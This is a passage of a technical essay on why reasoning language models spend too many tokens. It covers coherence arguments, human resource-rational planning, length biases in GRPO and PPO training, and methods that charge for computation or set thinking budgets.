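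One problem is that some odd preferences never lead to a certain loss. Expected utility theory requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in return for a chance of something better. An agent that violates this might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of the bad outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without limit. Most people would think it pays too much, but no series of trades is guaranteed to leave it worse off. An AI agent that always ran one more check of its answer, however small the chance of an error, would have the same kind of preference. This form of overthinking could therefore persist in an agent that nobody can exploit.

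Bales also argues that protection against exploitation brings limited benefits. An agent with circular preferences can lose money by chance if events lead it through the wrong series of choices. But to exploit it deliberately, someone would have to know about its preferences, want to take advantage of them and be able to offer the right trades. Anyone that determined could instead use fraud or threats, which also work on agents with consistent preferences. Companies face strong competition, yet their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Alice and Bob may prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. Companies seem to manage anyway, presumably because the problem rarely costs them much or because voting has other advantages.

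This objection is weaker against the prediction that optimization will remove wasted computation. Circular preferences do harm only when an agent faces a particular series of choices, but an agent that reasons for too long raises someone's costs on every question.

Bales points out that deciding exactly as expected utility theory requires is computationally intractable when an agent represents the world in fine detail, and that effort spent on making an agent consistent could go toward making it better at something else. Pressure to save computation can therefore work against pressure to be consistent. An agent might become more efficient but less coherent if rules of thumb that occasionally conflict are the most efficient way to handle most questions.

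Greater intelligence might also make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected utility theory, possibly because humans have more complicated preferences, which can conflict in more ways. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* objects that AI development is very different from the process that produced humans and animals, so the comparison may tell us little about AI.

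Another difficulty is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. These seemingly inconsistent trades make sense if the agent values having a banana at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that. Similarly, someone could describe an agent that always uses 20,000 tokens as valuing long reasoning. The forecast makes a real prediction only if the forecaster first specifies what the agent should be maximizing, such as the value to the user of a right answer minus the cost of the tokens.

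Bales ends with the weaker claim that pressure will push AI toward approximating an agent that avoids exploitation, especially in situations the AI is likely to meet. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the research group AI Impacts similarly expects some pressure toward coherence but says that it may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". The pressure can change an agent without outside help only if the agent can detect the problem, stands to lose enough to make it a priority, treats the loss as a reason to change, and can alter its own preferences.

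Language models in ordinary use don't meet the last of these conditions, but pressure to remove waste can also come from other sources. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* lists incentives for whoever or whatever produces the agent, and advantages for coherent agents in competition with others. But the makers have more reason to remove waste that costs them something than waste that only their customers pay for.

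### What pressure needs in order to remove waste

If developers and training do most of the optimizing, they will remove wasted computation only under four conditions. The selection process has to take computation use into account, less wasteful variants have to exist, the savings have to outweigh the effort of finding them, and the optimization target has to stay stable for long enough.

On the $1 question, an optimization process that rewards only right answers will select an agent that uses 20,000 tokens over one that stops at 3,670, and a stronger process will do so more reliably. If the process also subtracts the price of the tokens, it will select the agent that stops earlier. Strong optimization therefore removes wasted thought only if the objective includes the price of tokens, and only some training methods include it.

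Even when the cost of computation affects selection, the process can choose only among the variants it produces. Suppose a final check costs 1 cent and catches an error on one question in twenty, and correcting the error is worth $1. The checks bring in 5 cents per question on average, so dropping them all would lose 4 cents per question after costs, even though nineteen out of twenty change nothing and might look wasteful to a person reading the agent's reasoning. Optimization can remove the useless checks only if some variant predicts which answers don't need one. Perfect predictions would save less than a cent per question, so making them has to cost less than that.

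Finding a better variant also takes computation, and smaller savings are harder to detect. On the $1 question, an agent that stops at 3,670 tokens earns about 57 cents more per question than one that uses 20,000, so a tester would need only a handful of questions to see the difference. Its advantage over an agent that uses 5,000 tokens is only 1.4 cents, which is easily hidden by luck in getting answers right or wrong. The tester would have to run each agent on about 5,200 questions before the expected difference was twice its standard error. If the answers to the test questions are worth nothing, the tokens for this comparison cost about $1,800, and the better agent has to answer about 124,000 real questions to earn that back. A company that handles millions of similar questions should run the comparison, but it may never be worthwhile for an unusual task. Optimization should therefore remove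 large and common waste well before it removes small or rare waste.

A change in price or in the mix of tasks can eliminate the saving before those 124,000 questions arrive. The best stopping point can also shift as the agent improves. If the agent learns to get the same benefit from half as many tokens, its best stopping point on the $1 question falls from 3,670 tokens to about 2,530, and a habit it learned earlier in training now makes it think for too long. Bales notes that developers currently apply optimization in a training environment, so agents may approximate expected utility maximizers mainly in situations that resemble it. Agents may also have good stopping habits mainly in those situations.

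### How well people use limited thought

Evolution arguably met these conditions for human beings. A brain uses energy and a slow decision can be dangerous, so overthinking harms the creature that does it, and selection had a very long time to act. People also learn during their lives. Psychologists study the result with resource-rational analysis, in which they work out the best way to think under an assumed penalty for thinking and compare it with what people do. Some shortcuts that people take could be good by this standard. For example, *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a proposal that people who meet an unpromising step in a plan ignore everything that would follow from it.

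According to *Naturalistic reinforcement learning*, a review of work on learning and decision-making, one study found that people plan in broadly the same way as an optimal model that balances reward against the amount of computation used. Participants moved a spider through a web, choosing three steps to collect as many points as possible. Sixteen places on the web each hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Participants could click on a place to reveal its value, but every click meant a three-second wait. The clicks stood in for steps of planning, so the experimenters could see what people considered and when they stopped.

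In the first experiment, participants earned an average of 4.94 points more than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points less than the best possible average for the same number of clicks. They usually explored whichever path looked best so far. Like the optimal model, they tended to stop once the best path was well ahead of the next best, but they responded less strongly to the size of the lead (the regression coefficient was 1.68 for people and 4.64 for the model). Random variation in people's choices could explain part of this difference.

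The second experiment gives better evidence that people adapt. The new webs had four separate paths of five steps each. When the large gains and losses were all at the first step, the best strategy was to look at the start of every path. When they were all at the last step, the best strategy was to follow one path to its end before looking at another. When they could be anywhere, the best strategy was to keep exploring the path that looked best. Participants changed their strategies in the same way, which they would not have done if they planned by a fixed habit.

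People did have one clear habit, which was to plan forward from the spider's position even when a third experiment let them click anywhere. In a web where large rewards could be anywhere, 92.4% of their clicks were on places right after one they had already revealed, compared with 75.5% for the optimal model. This hurt their performance very little, because planning strictly forward worked almost as well there. When the largest rewards were at the ends of the paths, where the habit would have hurt more, participants most often started at the end. Yudkowsky's argument implies roughly this pattern, in which harmful lapses disappear and harmless ones remain.

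The review's summary is slightly too favorable to the optimal model. In the first experiment, the model best explained the behavior of 45 participants, but versions of a simple rule (explore the most promising path first) did better for another 41. The simple rule also predicted behavior better in one of the second experiment's three webs. People may therefore have used good rules of thumb without calculating the value of each click. That would be compatible with bounded optimality.

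A more serious objection is that researchers can choose a cost function to fit the behavior. The experimenters didn't know how much each participant minded waiting three seconds, so they estimated the cost of a click from that participant's choices. This gave frequent clickers a lower estimated cost than infrequent ones, so both could count as optimal. An analyst with enough freedom to choose the cost could justify almost any amount of thinking, just as Bales could find a utility function for the agent that paid to swap fruit.

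The study limits this freedom in several ways. The optimal model in the first experiment had one main adjustable number per person, and the experimenters tested its predictions on trials they hadn't used to set it. The 0.92-point shortfall doesn't depend on the estimated cost, because it compares people with the best strategy for the same number of clicks. But it measures only how well people chose what to think about, not whether they thought for the right length of time. Experimenters studying AI agents can avoid the problem by stating the stakes and the token price in advance, so they can't explain away a badly timed stop by assuming a different cost.

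## How training that ignores length produces long reasoning

Training that rewards right answers without penalizing length doesn't directly discourage wasted tokens, but it doesn't necessarily favor long reasoning either. The extra tokens could come from the reward itself, from an unintended effect of how the learning algorithm weights long and short answers, or from patterns the model learned from people and other models. Each of these would add length in a different place.

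### When tokens are free

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that overthinking follows from the reward alone. In their model, a problem requires K successful advances, and at each step the reasoner can advance, idle or stop. Each attempt to advance succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. Idling means writing something that makes no progress, such as a restatement. Stopping produces the final answer, which is right if the reasoner has made at least K successful advances. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the number of steps.

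They prove that no policy with a finite expected number of steps is optimal, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. They conclude that any reward that ignores length will lead to overthinking, regardless of the algorithm, the starting model or the data.

The proof starts from any policy of finite expected length and improves it. Whenever the old policy would stop with fewer than K successes, the new one keeps advancing until it has K, so it always succeeds eventually. The next step in the proof is that the old policy must sometimes fail, because if it makes M attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᴹ, which is greater than zero.

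This last step is wrong because it treats the number of attempts as independent of their outcomes. A policy that can respond to earlier outcomes can stop *because* it has succeeded. For example, a policy that advances until its Kth success and then stops never fails, and it needs K/p attempts on average, or six if K is 3 and p is one half. The improved policy in the proof is another counterexample. It adds at most K/p attempts on average to a policy of finite expected length, so its expected length is also finite, and it always gets the answer right.

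How much of the theorem still holds depends on whether the reasoner can tell that it has succeeded. If it can, it earns a reward of 1 whether it stops at once or after another thousand idle steps, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages overthinking.

If the reasoner can't tell, the theorem holds, because every finite number of attempts leaves some chance of failure. But the incentive to continue shrinks quickly. With K equal to 3 and p equal to one half, a reasoner succeeds 66% of the time with 6 attempts, 95% with 10, and 99.98% with 20. A training process is unlikely to detect the remaining 0.02 percentage points.

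When training ignores length, the cost term in Russell and Wefald's formula for the value of computation is zero. An agent that uses information well should then do any computation that might improve its answer. This would produce long reasoning when the model is unsure of its answer, such as on a proof it can't fully check. It gives the model no reason to use thousands of tokens on a sum it is certain about.

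Reinforcement learning can favor shorter responses through a discount factor, a standard tool that shrinks a reward the later it arrives. With a factor of 0.9999 per token, a right answer after 10,000 tokens would earn 37% of the reward for an immediate one. But Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that language model developers commonly set the factor to 1, which removes the effect.

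A training run by Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, shows what can happen without a charge. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a small reasoning model from early 2025, and trained it further on math problems with a reward for right answers only. They then compared it with the original on four sets of competition problems:

| Problem set | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
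|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 3,994 | 5,006 | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 6,385 | 7,256 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 13,213 | 11,079 | 52.4% | 57.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 14,032 | 12,540 | 39.4% | 44.7% |

Reasoning got longer on the two easier sets, where accuracy barely moved, and shorter on the two harder ones, where accuracy rose. Neither the original theorem nor the corrected version predicts this pattern. Under the corrected version, reasoning should grow on problems where the model is least sure. Attempts on hard problems may have become shorter because training runs cap their length. An attempt that reaches the cap before giving an answer gets no reward, so the cap acts as a crude penalty on the longest attempts. On MATH500, where the model was already nearly always right, the reward seems to have depended little on length, so a weak influence from another source could determine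 how long the reasoning got.

The mathematical model also leaves out reasoning that makes answers worse. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes "answer drift", in which a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends on a wrong one. Rewarding right answers discourages drift, but training may not find the better policy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from 2025, with and without a length penalty. Without one, it used over 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2024 and got 19.5% right. With the best penalty, it used about 6,600 and got 24.7% right. The longer reasoning was therefore worse even when judged only on right answers.

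Nohara and colleagues also looked at the answer each model gave most often across repeated attempts. In most of their experiments, this answer was right on more problems as reasoning got longer, but individual attempts varied more around it. Long reasoning could therefore help a user who takes a majority vote over many attempts and hurt one who asks once. On AIME 2025, the hardest of their math tests, the accuracy of the Qwen3-4B-Base models rose with length throughout, from 13.3% to 21.5%, so some of the length that training adds is useful.

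### An accident of averaging

Many open reasoning models learn through an algorithm called GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each problem, it takes a group of scored attempts, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones whenever the group contains both. Training then adjusts the model to increase

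J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ rᵢₜ·Aᵢ

where G is the number of attempts, |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, Aᵢ is its advantage, and rᵢₜ is the new probability of token t divided by the old one. (The full version also limits how much credit an update can get for moving a ratio far from 1.)

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that dividing by |oᵢ|, the number of tokens in an answer, gives each token of a longer answer a smaller share of the advantage. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages the tokens of a long wrong answer less than those of a short one. It also encourages the tokens of a short right answer more than those of a long one. Over many updates, wrong answers should get longer and right answers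 shorter.

Dividing the penalty for a wrong answer by its length can shift a model toward longer answers, because the choice between a short and a long answer often depends on a few tokens. Suppose the first token commits the model to either a 100-token approach or a 1,000-token approach, and both fail. Training pushes down the first token of the short approach ten times as hard as the first token of the long one, so the model shifts toward the long approach. Fatemi and colleagues object that the total penalty doesn't shrink, since a longer answer has more tokens to add up, which is true but doesn't change the penalty on the first token. They use nearly the same argument as this one to show why GRPO tends to favor the shorter of two right answers.

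They also identify an effect on length that doesn't depend on the division. When an answer is wrong, training lowers the probability of every token in it, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes less likely to stop at that point next time. A right answer has the opposite effect.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the answer's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model from 2024, on high-school competition problems. Answers got longer as the model improved under both methods, but only GRPO's answers kept getting longer after improvement slowed. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy. The experiment suggests that the averaging caused part of the growth in the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Many people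 had taken that growth as a sign of developing skill.

The size of the effect varies. *R²PO* (2026) found a small one, at least early in training. After 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to grade-school math problems had grown from 281 tokens to 295 on average, while right answers stayed at 212. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO left wrong answers much longer than right ones. They saw no such instability in a model that had already learned to write long reasoning, whose attempts at any one problem varied less in length. When all attempts are about equally long, dividing by length changes little.

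### The same pattern in an older algorithm

Before GRPO, most developers used PPO, which trains a second network to estimate, at each token, how well the attempt is going. PPO passes credit for the final result back through the text, and a setting λ determines how quickly the credit fades. Fatemi and colleagues proved that when λ is below 1, the average loss for an attempt of T tokens is roughly proportional to

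−R / (T·(1 − λ))

where R is the reward minus what the second network expected just before the end. With the usual λ of 0.95, a wrong answer with an R of −1 has an average loss of 0.02 at 1,000 tokens and 0.002 at 10,000. Training aims to reduce the loss, so they conclude that PPO favors long wrong answers and short right ones.

The theorem shows how the loss varies with length, but it only makes the effect plausible, because training changes token probabilities and doesn't search directly for attempts with a small loss. The theorem also assumes that the software averages the loss over the attempt's length. PPO's original formula has no such average, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source versions they examined. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where dividing by length is harmless because every text fills a window of the same size. The two papers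 may therefore largely be describing the same cause.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every attempt got the same reward of −0.5, so the reward didn't distinguish better reasoning from worse. The answers still got longer, and the loss fell as they did. When they tried GRPO on four problems of this kind, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Identical scores make every advantage zero in GRPO, which left only a term that penalizes departures from the original model. That penalty is probably smaller for short answers. Neither change in length can have come from the value of thinking, since no amount of thinking had earned a better reward.

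The pattern reverses when a model trains on problems it sometimes solves. Fatemi and colleagues gave two distilled DeepSeek models a second round of PPO on just eight math problems. Average response length fell by 54% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger, although the reward did not penalize length. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because of a large gain on science questions; on the three math tests, it fell by one to three points. The difficulty of the training problems can therefore affect length as much as the reward does, because models learn to write more when they mostly fail in training and less when they mostly succeed.

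### Do current methods still have the problem?

The choice of averaging rule still affects accuracy, but no one rule is always better. Huang, Zeng and colleagues report in *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) that standard GRPO still averages within each answer, while a popular training library now averages over all the tokens in a group by default. They argue that the newer rule is also flawed, because if wrong answers average 2,000 tokens and right ones 1,000, the wrong answers get twice the weight. In their tests, the newer rule gave higher accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the older one did for Qwen3-1.7B.

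Huang and colleagues arguably describe a problem of stability more than a push toward a particular length. Liu and colleagues derived their constant divisor from the exact gradient of the expected reward, in which a long answer counts for more because it contains more decisions. These uneven weights can still make training erratic. As a compromise, Huang and colleagues average over tokens separately for right and wrong answers, and the gains from this method lasted better late in training. They report its effect on accuracy but not on the length of the finished models' answers.

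In other settings the original division makes answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that reads images and text, with GRPO and with GSPO, a newer algorithm that also divides by length. With everything else held the same, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. GSPO discards more of the learning signal from wrong answers, so right answers dominate, and dividing by length favors the shorter ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues call the bias "not very significant" under GRPO, where right and wrong answers roughly balance. The training data also affected length under GSPO, as answers shrank on one set of problems but grew when the set also included harder math.

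*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a similar case from computer vision, where a model lists the objects in a crowded image. Early in training, short lists tended to score better, so dividing by length taught the model to list fewer objects.

Dr. GRPO's benefit for accuracy is also modest. Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from 2025 with each method, and it averaged 58.1% on four math benchmarks with Dr. GRPO and 57.0% with GRPO. Almost all of the difference came from one benchmark, AIME 2025.

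*What Broke & Why*, a practitioners' guide from November 2026, still lists the length bias among GRPO's faults and Dr. GRPO among the repairs. *ARLArena* (2026) describes the same choice in training agents, where averaging within each attempt penalizes long failures lightly and averaging over all tokens gives long attempts more weight. The companies with the most capable models don't publish their training code, so outsiders can't tell which rule they used. The measurements here come from small open models, mostly first released in 2024 or 2025.

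### Habits from raters and from other models

Developers can't check most conversations for a right answer, so they often train on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer longer responses, perhaps because they look more thorough, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) examines this link between length and reward.

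Li and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, with its reasoning mode turned off. After training against a reward model, its average response on a benchmark of difficult chat requests doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A version trained with a length penalty scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement didn't require the extra text. On a second benchmark, the smaller Qwen3-4B's responses grew from 737 tokens to 1,993 while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

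A reward model with such a preference encourages length more strongly than one that is indifferent to it, because it rewards length directly. But if the reward model scores only the final answer, the preference should lengthen answers and not the hidden reasoning before them. Li and colleagues measured the doubling in visible responses, so it is weak evidence about the length of hidden reasoning.

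Distillation can pass on reasoning habits directly. A developer has a strong model, the teacher, write out solutions, then trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them token by token. This makes the student more likely to copy everything in the teacher's solutions, including where they stop and any third check of the same result, whether or not that check was useful. Even if the teacher stopped at the ideal point, the student's ideal stopping point is probably different, because the student has different abilities and costs less per token.

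Zhai and colleagues argue that student models inherit reasoning of unlimited expected length from teachers whose training ignored length. That claim depends on the faulty theorem, but students could still copy a teacher's long but finite reasoning. When they ranked seven areas of math by how much of a model's reasoning was unnecessary, the rankings for DeepSeek-R1 and a 7-billion-parameter student distilled from it had a correlation of 0.89. That was the closest match among the four models they tested, though seven areas is a small sample.

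However, the student didn't copy the teacher's amount of reasoning. In correct solutions to grade-school problems, the student averaged 5.5 steps and the teacher 12.0. On harder competition problems, the student averaged 32.4 and the teacher 21.3. Distillation seems to have taught the student something about where to think at length, but not how much to think. Fatemi and colleagues' eight-problem training worked on distilled models too, so such habits can be quite easy to change.

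Liu, Chen and colleagues gave math questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning to make R1-Zero. Even before that training, it wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but its reflections didn't necessarily make it more accurate. Reinforcement learning may therefore have amplified a way of writing that the model had already learned from ordinary text.

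### Telling the sources apart

Each source of length should respond to a different experiment:

| Source | Where it adds tokens | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward with free tokens | Problems where the model can't tell whether it is right | A reliable way for the model to check its answer |
| Dividing by answer length | Wrong answers, while right ones get shorter | Retraining with a constant divisor |
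| Reward model that prefers length | Whatever text the reward model reads, on any kind of request | Retraining with a reward model that ignores length |
| Distillation | Kinds of problems on which the teacher wrote at length | Retraining on a teacher with shorter solutions |

Fatemi and colleagues found that wrong answers were longer than right ones in every model they examined. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model averaged 3,204 tokens when right and 10,436 when wrong, and Phi-4, which isn't a reasoning model, averaged 529 and 1,107. Hard problems produce both long attempts and errors, so the gap would exist without any bias in training. Identifying the cause requires comparing two training runs that differ in only one respect. For example, the formula Li and colleagues give for GRPO doesn't divide by length, so if their code matches it, the division can't explain the extra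 thousand tokens in their MATH500 result.

Charging for tokens would also affect the sources differently. If free tokens were the only problem, the right price would correct it, but a preference for length lowers the effective price. Suppose tokens cost 4 cents per thousand on the $1 question from the worked example, and the reward model adds 2 cents of reward per thousand tokens. The agent then learns as if tokens cost 2 cents per thousand, and its best stopping point moves from 3,670 tokens to about 5,050. If the reward model adds 4 cents or more, the agent has no reason to stop.

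## How training can charge for computation

A developer can include the cost of tokens in the training reward. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

R = 1{right} − λ·n

Here 1{right} is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, n is the number of tokens, and λ converts tokens into units of right answers. To match the user's interests, λ should equal the price of a token divided by the value of a right answer. With tokens at 4 cents per thousand, λ should be 0.04 per thousand tokens when a right answer is worth $1, as in the worked example, and 0.004 when it is worth $10.

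A model that trains at one rate learns the right amount of thinking for one level of stakes. Suppose it learns the $1 rate perfectly and then uses 3,670 tokens on every question with the same accuracy curve:

| Value of a right answer | Best number of tokens | Best net value | Net value at 3,670 tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0 | $0.04 | −$0.06 | $0.10 |
| $1 | 3,670 | $0.67 | $0.67 | $0 |
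| $10 | 8,270 | $8.59 | $8.05 | $0.54 |
| $100 | 12,880 | $89.41 | $81.85 | $7.55 |

Even so, a model can learn a lot from training with a fixed rate. Such training rewards using more tokens on problems where they help and fewer where they don't, which is part of claim (b), that spending tracks the marginal value of thought. But the model can't learn to respond to stakes or prices, because neither varies during training.

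### Penalties on long right answers

Most length penalties don't have this simple form. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use

R = 1{right} · (1 − α·σ((n − m)/s))

The model attempts each problem eight times, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of its right answers. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 for very short answers to 1 for very long ones, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.2, a right answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9, and an extremely long one gets about 0.8, which is still more than a wrong answer gets.

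They trained two distilled DeepSeek models from January 2025 for 100 steps. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH500 fell from an average of about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With α at 0.2, it used 77% fewer tokens on grade-school problems than a version trained without a penalty, but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, while the retrained one answered within a few tokens.

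The formula builds in some of this apparent good judgment about where to think. Because it divides by s, the penalty for an extra token depends on the problem. If the lengths of right answers vary by about 500 tokens on an easy problem and 5,000 on a hard one, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward ten times as much on the easy problem, although the user pays the same for both. Arora and Zanette chose this design so that the penalty wouldn't fall too heavily on hard problems. With this design, cutting a 200-token answer by a quarter can also earn as much reward as cutting a 4,000-token answer by a quarter, although cutting the longer answer saves twenty times as much money.

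The penalty also applies only to correct answers. If a model solves a problem one time in twenty, the other nineteen attempts incur no penalty however long they are, so training does little to teach the model to give up early. Users, however, pay for failed attempts too. ALP, one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compared, weakens the penalty on problems where the model's accuracy is lower. This protects reasoning on hard problems that the model can sometimes solve, but it also puts almost no penalty on tokens spent on hopeless ones. Penalties of this kind could produce most of the reduction in waste that claim (a) predicts, but they are less likely to teach a model when to abandon a problem, which claim (b) requires.

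### Rewarding what the reasoning adds

De Sabbata and colleagues instead applied the value-of-computation formula to a whole chain of reasoning z:

R(z) = utility with z − utility without z − cost(z)

"Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models" gives a negative reward to reasoning that doesn't improve the answer, so the model does better to answer directly when reasoning wouldn't help. The training method is expert iteration, in which the model writes several chains of reasoning for each question, learns from the ones with the highest reward, and repeats the process. The experiments used Phi-2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, small models from 2023 and 2024 that are not reasoning models. The trained versions generated 20–37% fewer tokens than two standard methods, with similar accuracy.

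Training shortened Phi-2's output more in subjects where reasoning helped less. On MMLU, a general-knowledge exam not used in training, output fell by 35% in US history and 37% in macroeconomics, where reasoning seemed to hurt accuracy, but by only 20% in chemistry and 12% in mathematics, where reasoning helped. This is better evidence for (b) than a link between length and difficulty would be. However, De Sabbata and colleagues picked these four subjects out of 57 as illustrations, and the reasoning chains were only about a hundred tokens long. The reward also still has a single exchange rate.

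Lee and colleagues apply a similar idea within a chain of reasoning. Their method, DASH, splits the chain wherever the model gives an intermediate answer. Training encourages segments that end in a right answer and discourages those that end in a wrong one, with less credit each time the model reaches the same right answer again. Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised their Nemotron model's average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.5%, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. DASH could teach a model which kinds of further thinking tend to help, but not how much that help is worth, because this version has no explicit penalty for using tokens.

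### Putting the budget in the prompt

Another approach leaves the amount of thinking to the user. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each training problem, with a random target between 100 and 4,000. The first version of their reward is

R = 1{right} − α·|target − n|

With their α of 0.0003, a right answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7. Below the target, this formula pays the model to write more, even if it has already solved the problem. The resulting model, L1-Exact, therefore spends about the same on easy and hard problems. A second version treats the target as a maximum:

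R = 1{right} · clip(α·(target − n) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly at the limit gets a reward of 0.5, a shorter one gets more, and one slightly over the limit still gets some reward. L1-Max, the model trained this way, often used as few as half the tokens of L1-Exact and performed better.

Both models have 1.5 billion parameters and come from DeepScaleR, an open math model from early 2025. L1-Exact's average length on math problems was within about 3% of the target, but larger overshoots and undershoots partly cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error, which doesn't let them cancel, was 18%. The models also reasoned differently at different budgets, with words associated with checking and self-correction about twice as common in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones.

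A model that follows a budget can be part of a system that satisfies (b), but something else has to choose the budget. The best budget can also lie outside the range the model trained on. For the $10 question, it is more than twice the longest target in L1's training. A more direct way to train for (b) would be to vary the value of a right answer and the price of a token between training problems, and state both in the prompt. L1's results suggest that a model can learn to adjust its reasoning to a number in the prompt, but a length target is easier to use than a value and a price, since the model doesn't have to estimate how much more thinking would help.

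### A price that an outside program applies

Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, leave the language model unchanged and train a separate program to choose the budget. For a question x, the ideal budget is

b* = argmax [Acc(x, b) − λ·C(b)]

Acc(x, b) is the chance of a right answer with budget b, and C(b) is the cost of that budget. λ is what economists call a shadow price, set so that the budgets chosen for individual questions add up to the total budget. In the experiments, b is the number of separate responses the model writes before a majority vote, and can be 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16.

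They first collected 48 responses to each question and estimated the accuracy at each budget. They then searched for the λ that gave the desired average amount of computation. Finally, they trained a small classifier to predict the ideal budget from easily computed features of the question, such as its length, and from the model's uncertainty in one quick call.

The ideal budget is one response for easy questions, many for questions of medium difficulty, and one again for questions that the model almost never solves, which is the uneven pattern that (b) predicts. With budgets chosen by the classifier, DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, got 57.5% of 200 competition problems right, using an average of 2.73 responses per question. Random budgets averaging 2.98 responses gave 53.4%, and the ideal budgets gave 58.6%. The classifier chose the ideal budget at least 91% of the time in the main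 results, but only 82% in a test with ten random splits of the data.

The choices at the right λ do not always solve the original budget problem exactly, although Zhai, Li and colleagues describe them as an exact solution. In Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper example, no value of the hourly penalty leads to the best five-hour plan. At any penalty below 0.67 units, it would be worth spending six hours on the third city, which exceeds the five-hour limit. At any higher penalty, the total penalty for spending five hours on the other two cities is more than the 2.5 units saved. With thousands of questions, the error is negligible because it amounts to about one question's budget.

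This method adapts to new stakes and prices more easily than the others. If a right answer is worth $1 and each response costs 2 cents, λ is 0.02. If the stakes double, λ falls to 0.01, and the developer can recompute the ideal budgets from the stored accuracies and retrain the classifier in less than a second. The system as a whole could therefore satisfy (b), at least for choosing the number of responses, but the language model inside it would still write each response at its usual length.

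### Learning whether to think at all

A model can also learn to make a rough choice before it starts. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to begin each response with one of three words: NoThink, Short or Long. A right answer then earns

R = b·γⁿ

where b is 1.3 for NoThink, 1.2 for Short and 1.0 for Long. The factor γ is slightly below 1 for the two brief modes, so their reward shrinks with each token. NoThink pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to 3,000, and Long beyond that. A NoThink answer that runs past 1,024 tokens, or a Short one past 3,000, counts as wrong.

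On MATH-500, the trained model used 2,811 tokens per problem on average, down from 4,796, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. Models trained to use only one mode would need about 27% more tokens to match that accuracy. Without further training, the trained model used 76% fewer tokens than the original on grade-school problems and 12% fewer on AIME. Kassenaar and colleagues removed the differences in reward between modes for the last third of training, and the model kept using all three modes.

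The share of problems that went to Long rose steadily with difficulty. Under the inverted U, the hardest problems would instead get little computation because more wouldn't help. The reward also has no per-token penalty for Long, whose responses grew during training. The method could therefore produce (a), and it teaches the model to recognize difficulty, but nothing in the reward encourages the model to give up on a problem it can't solve.

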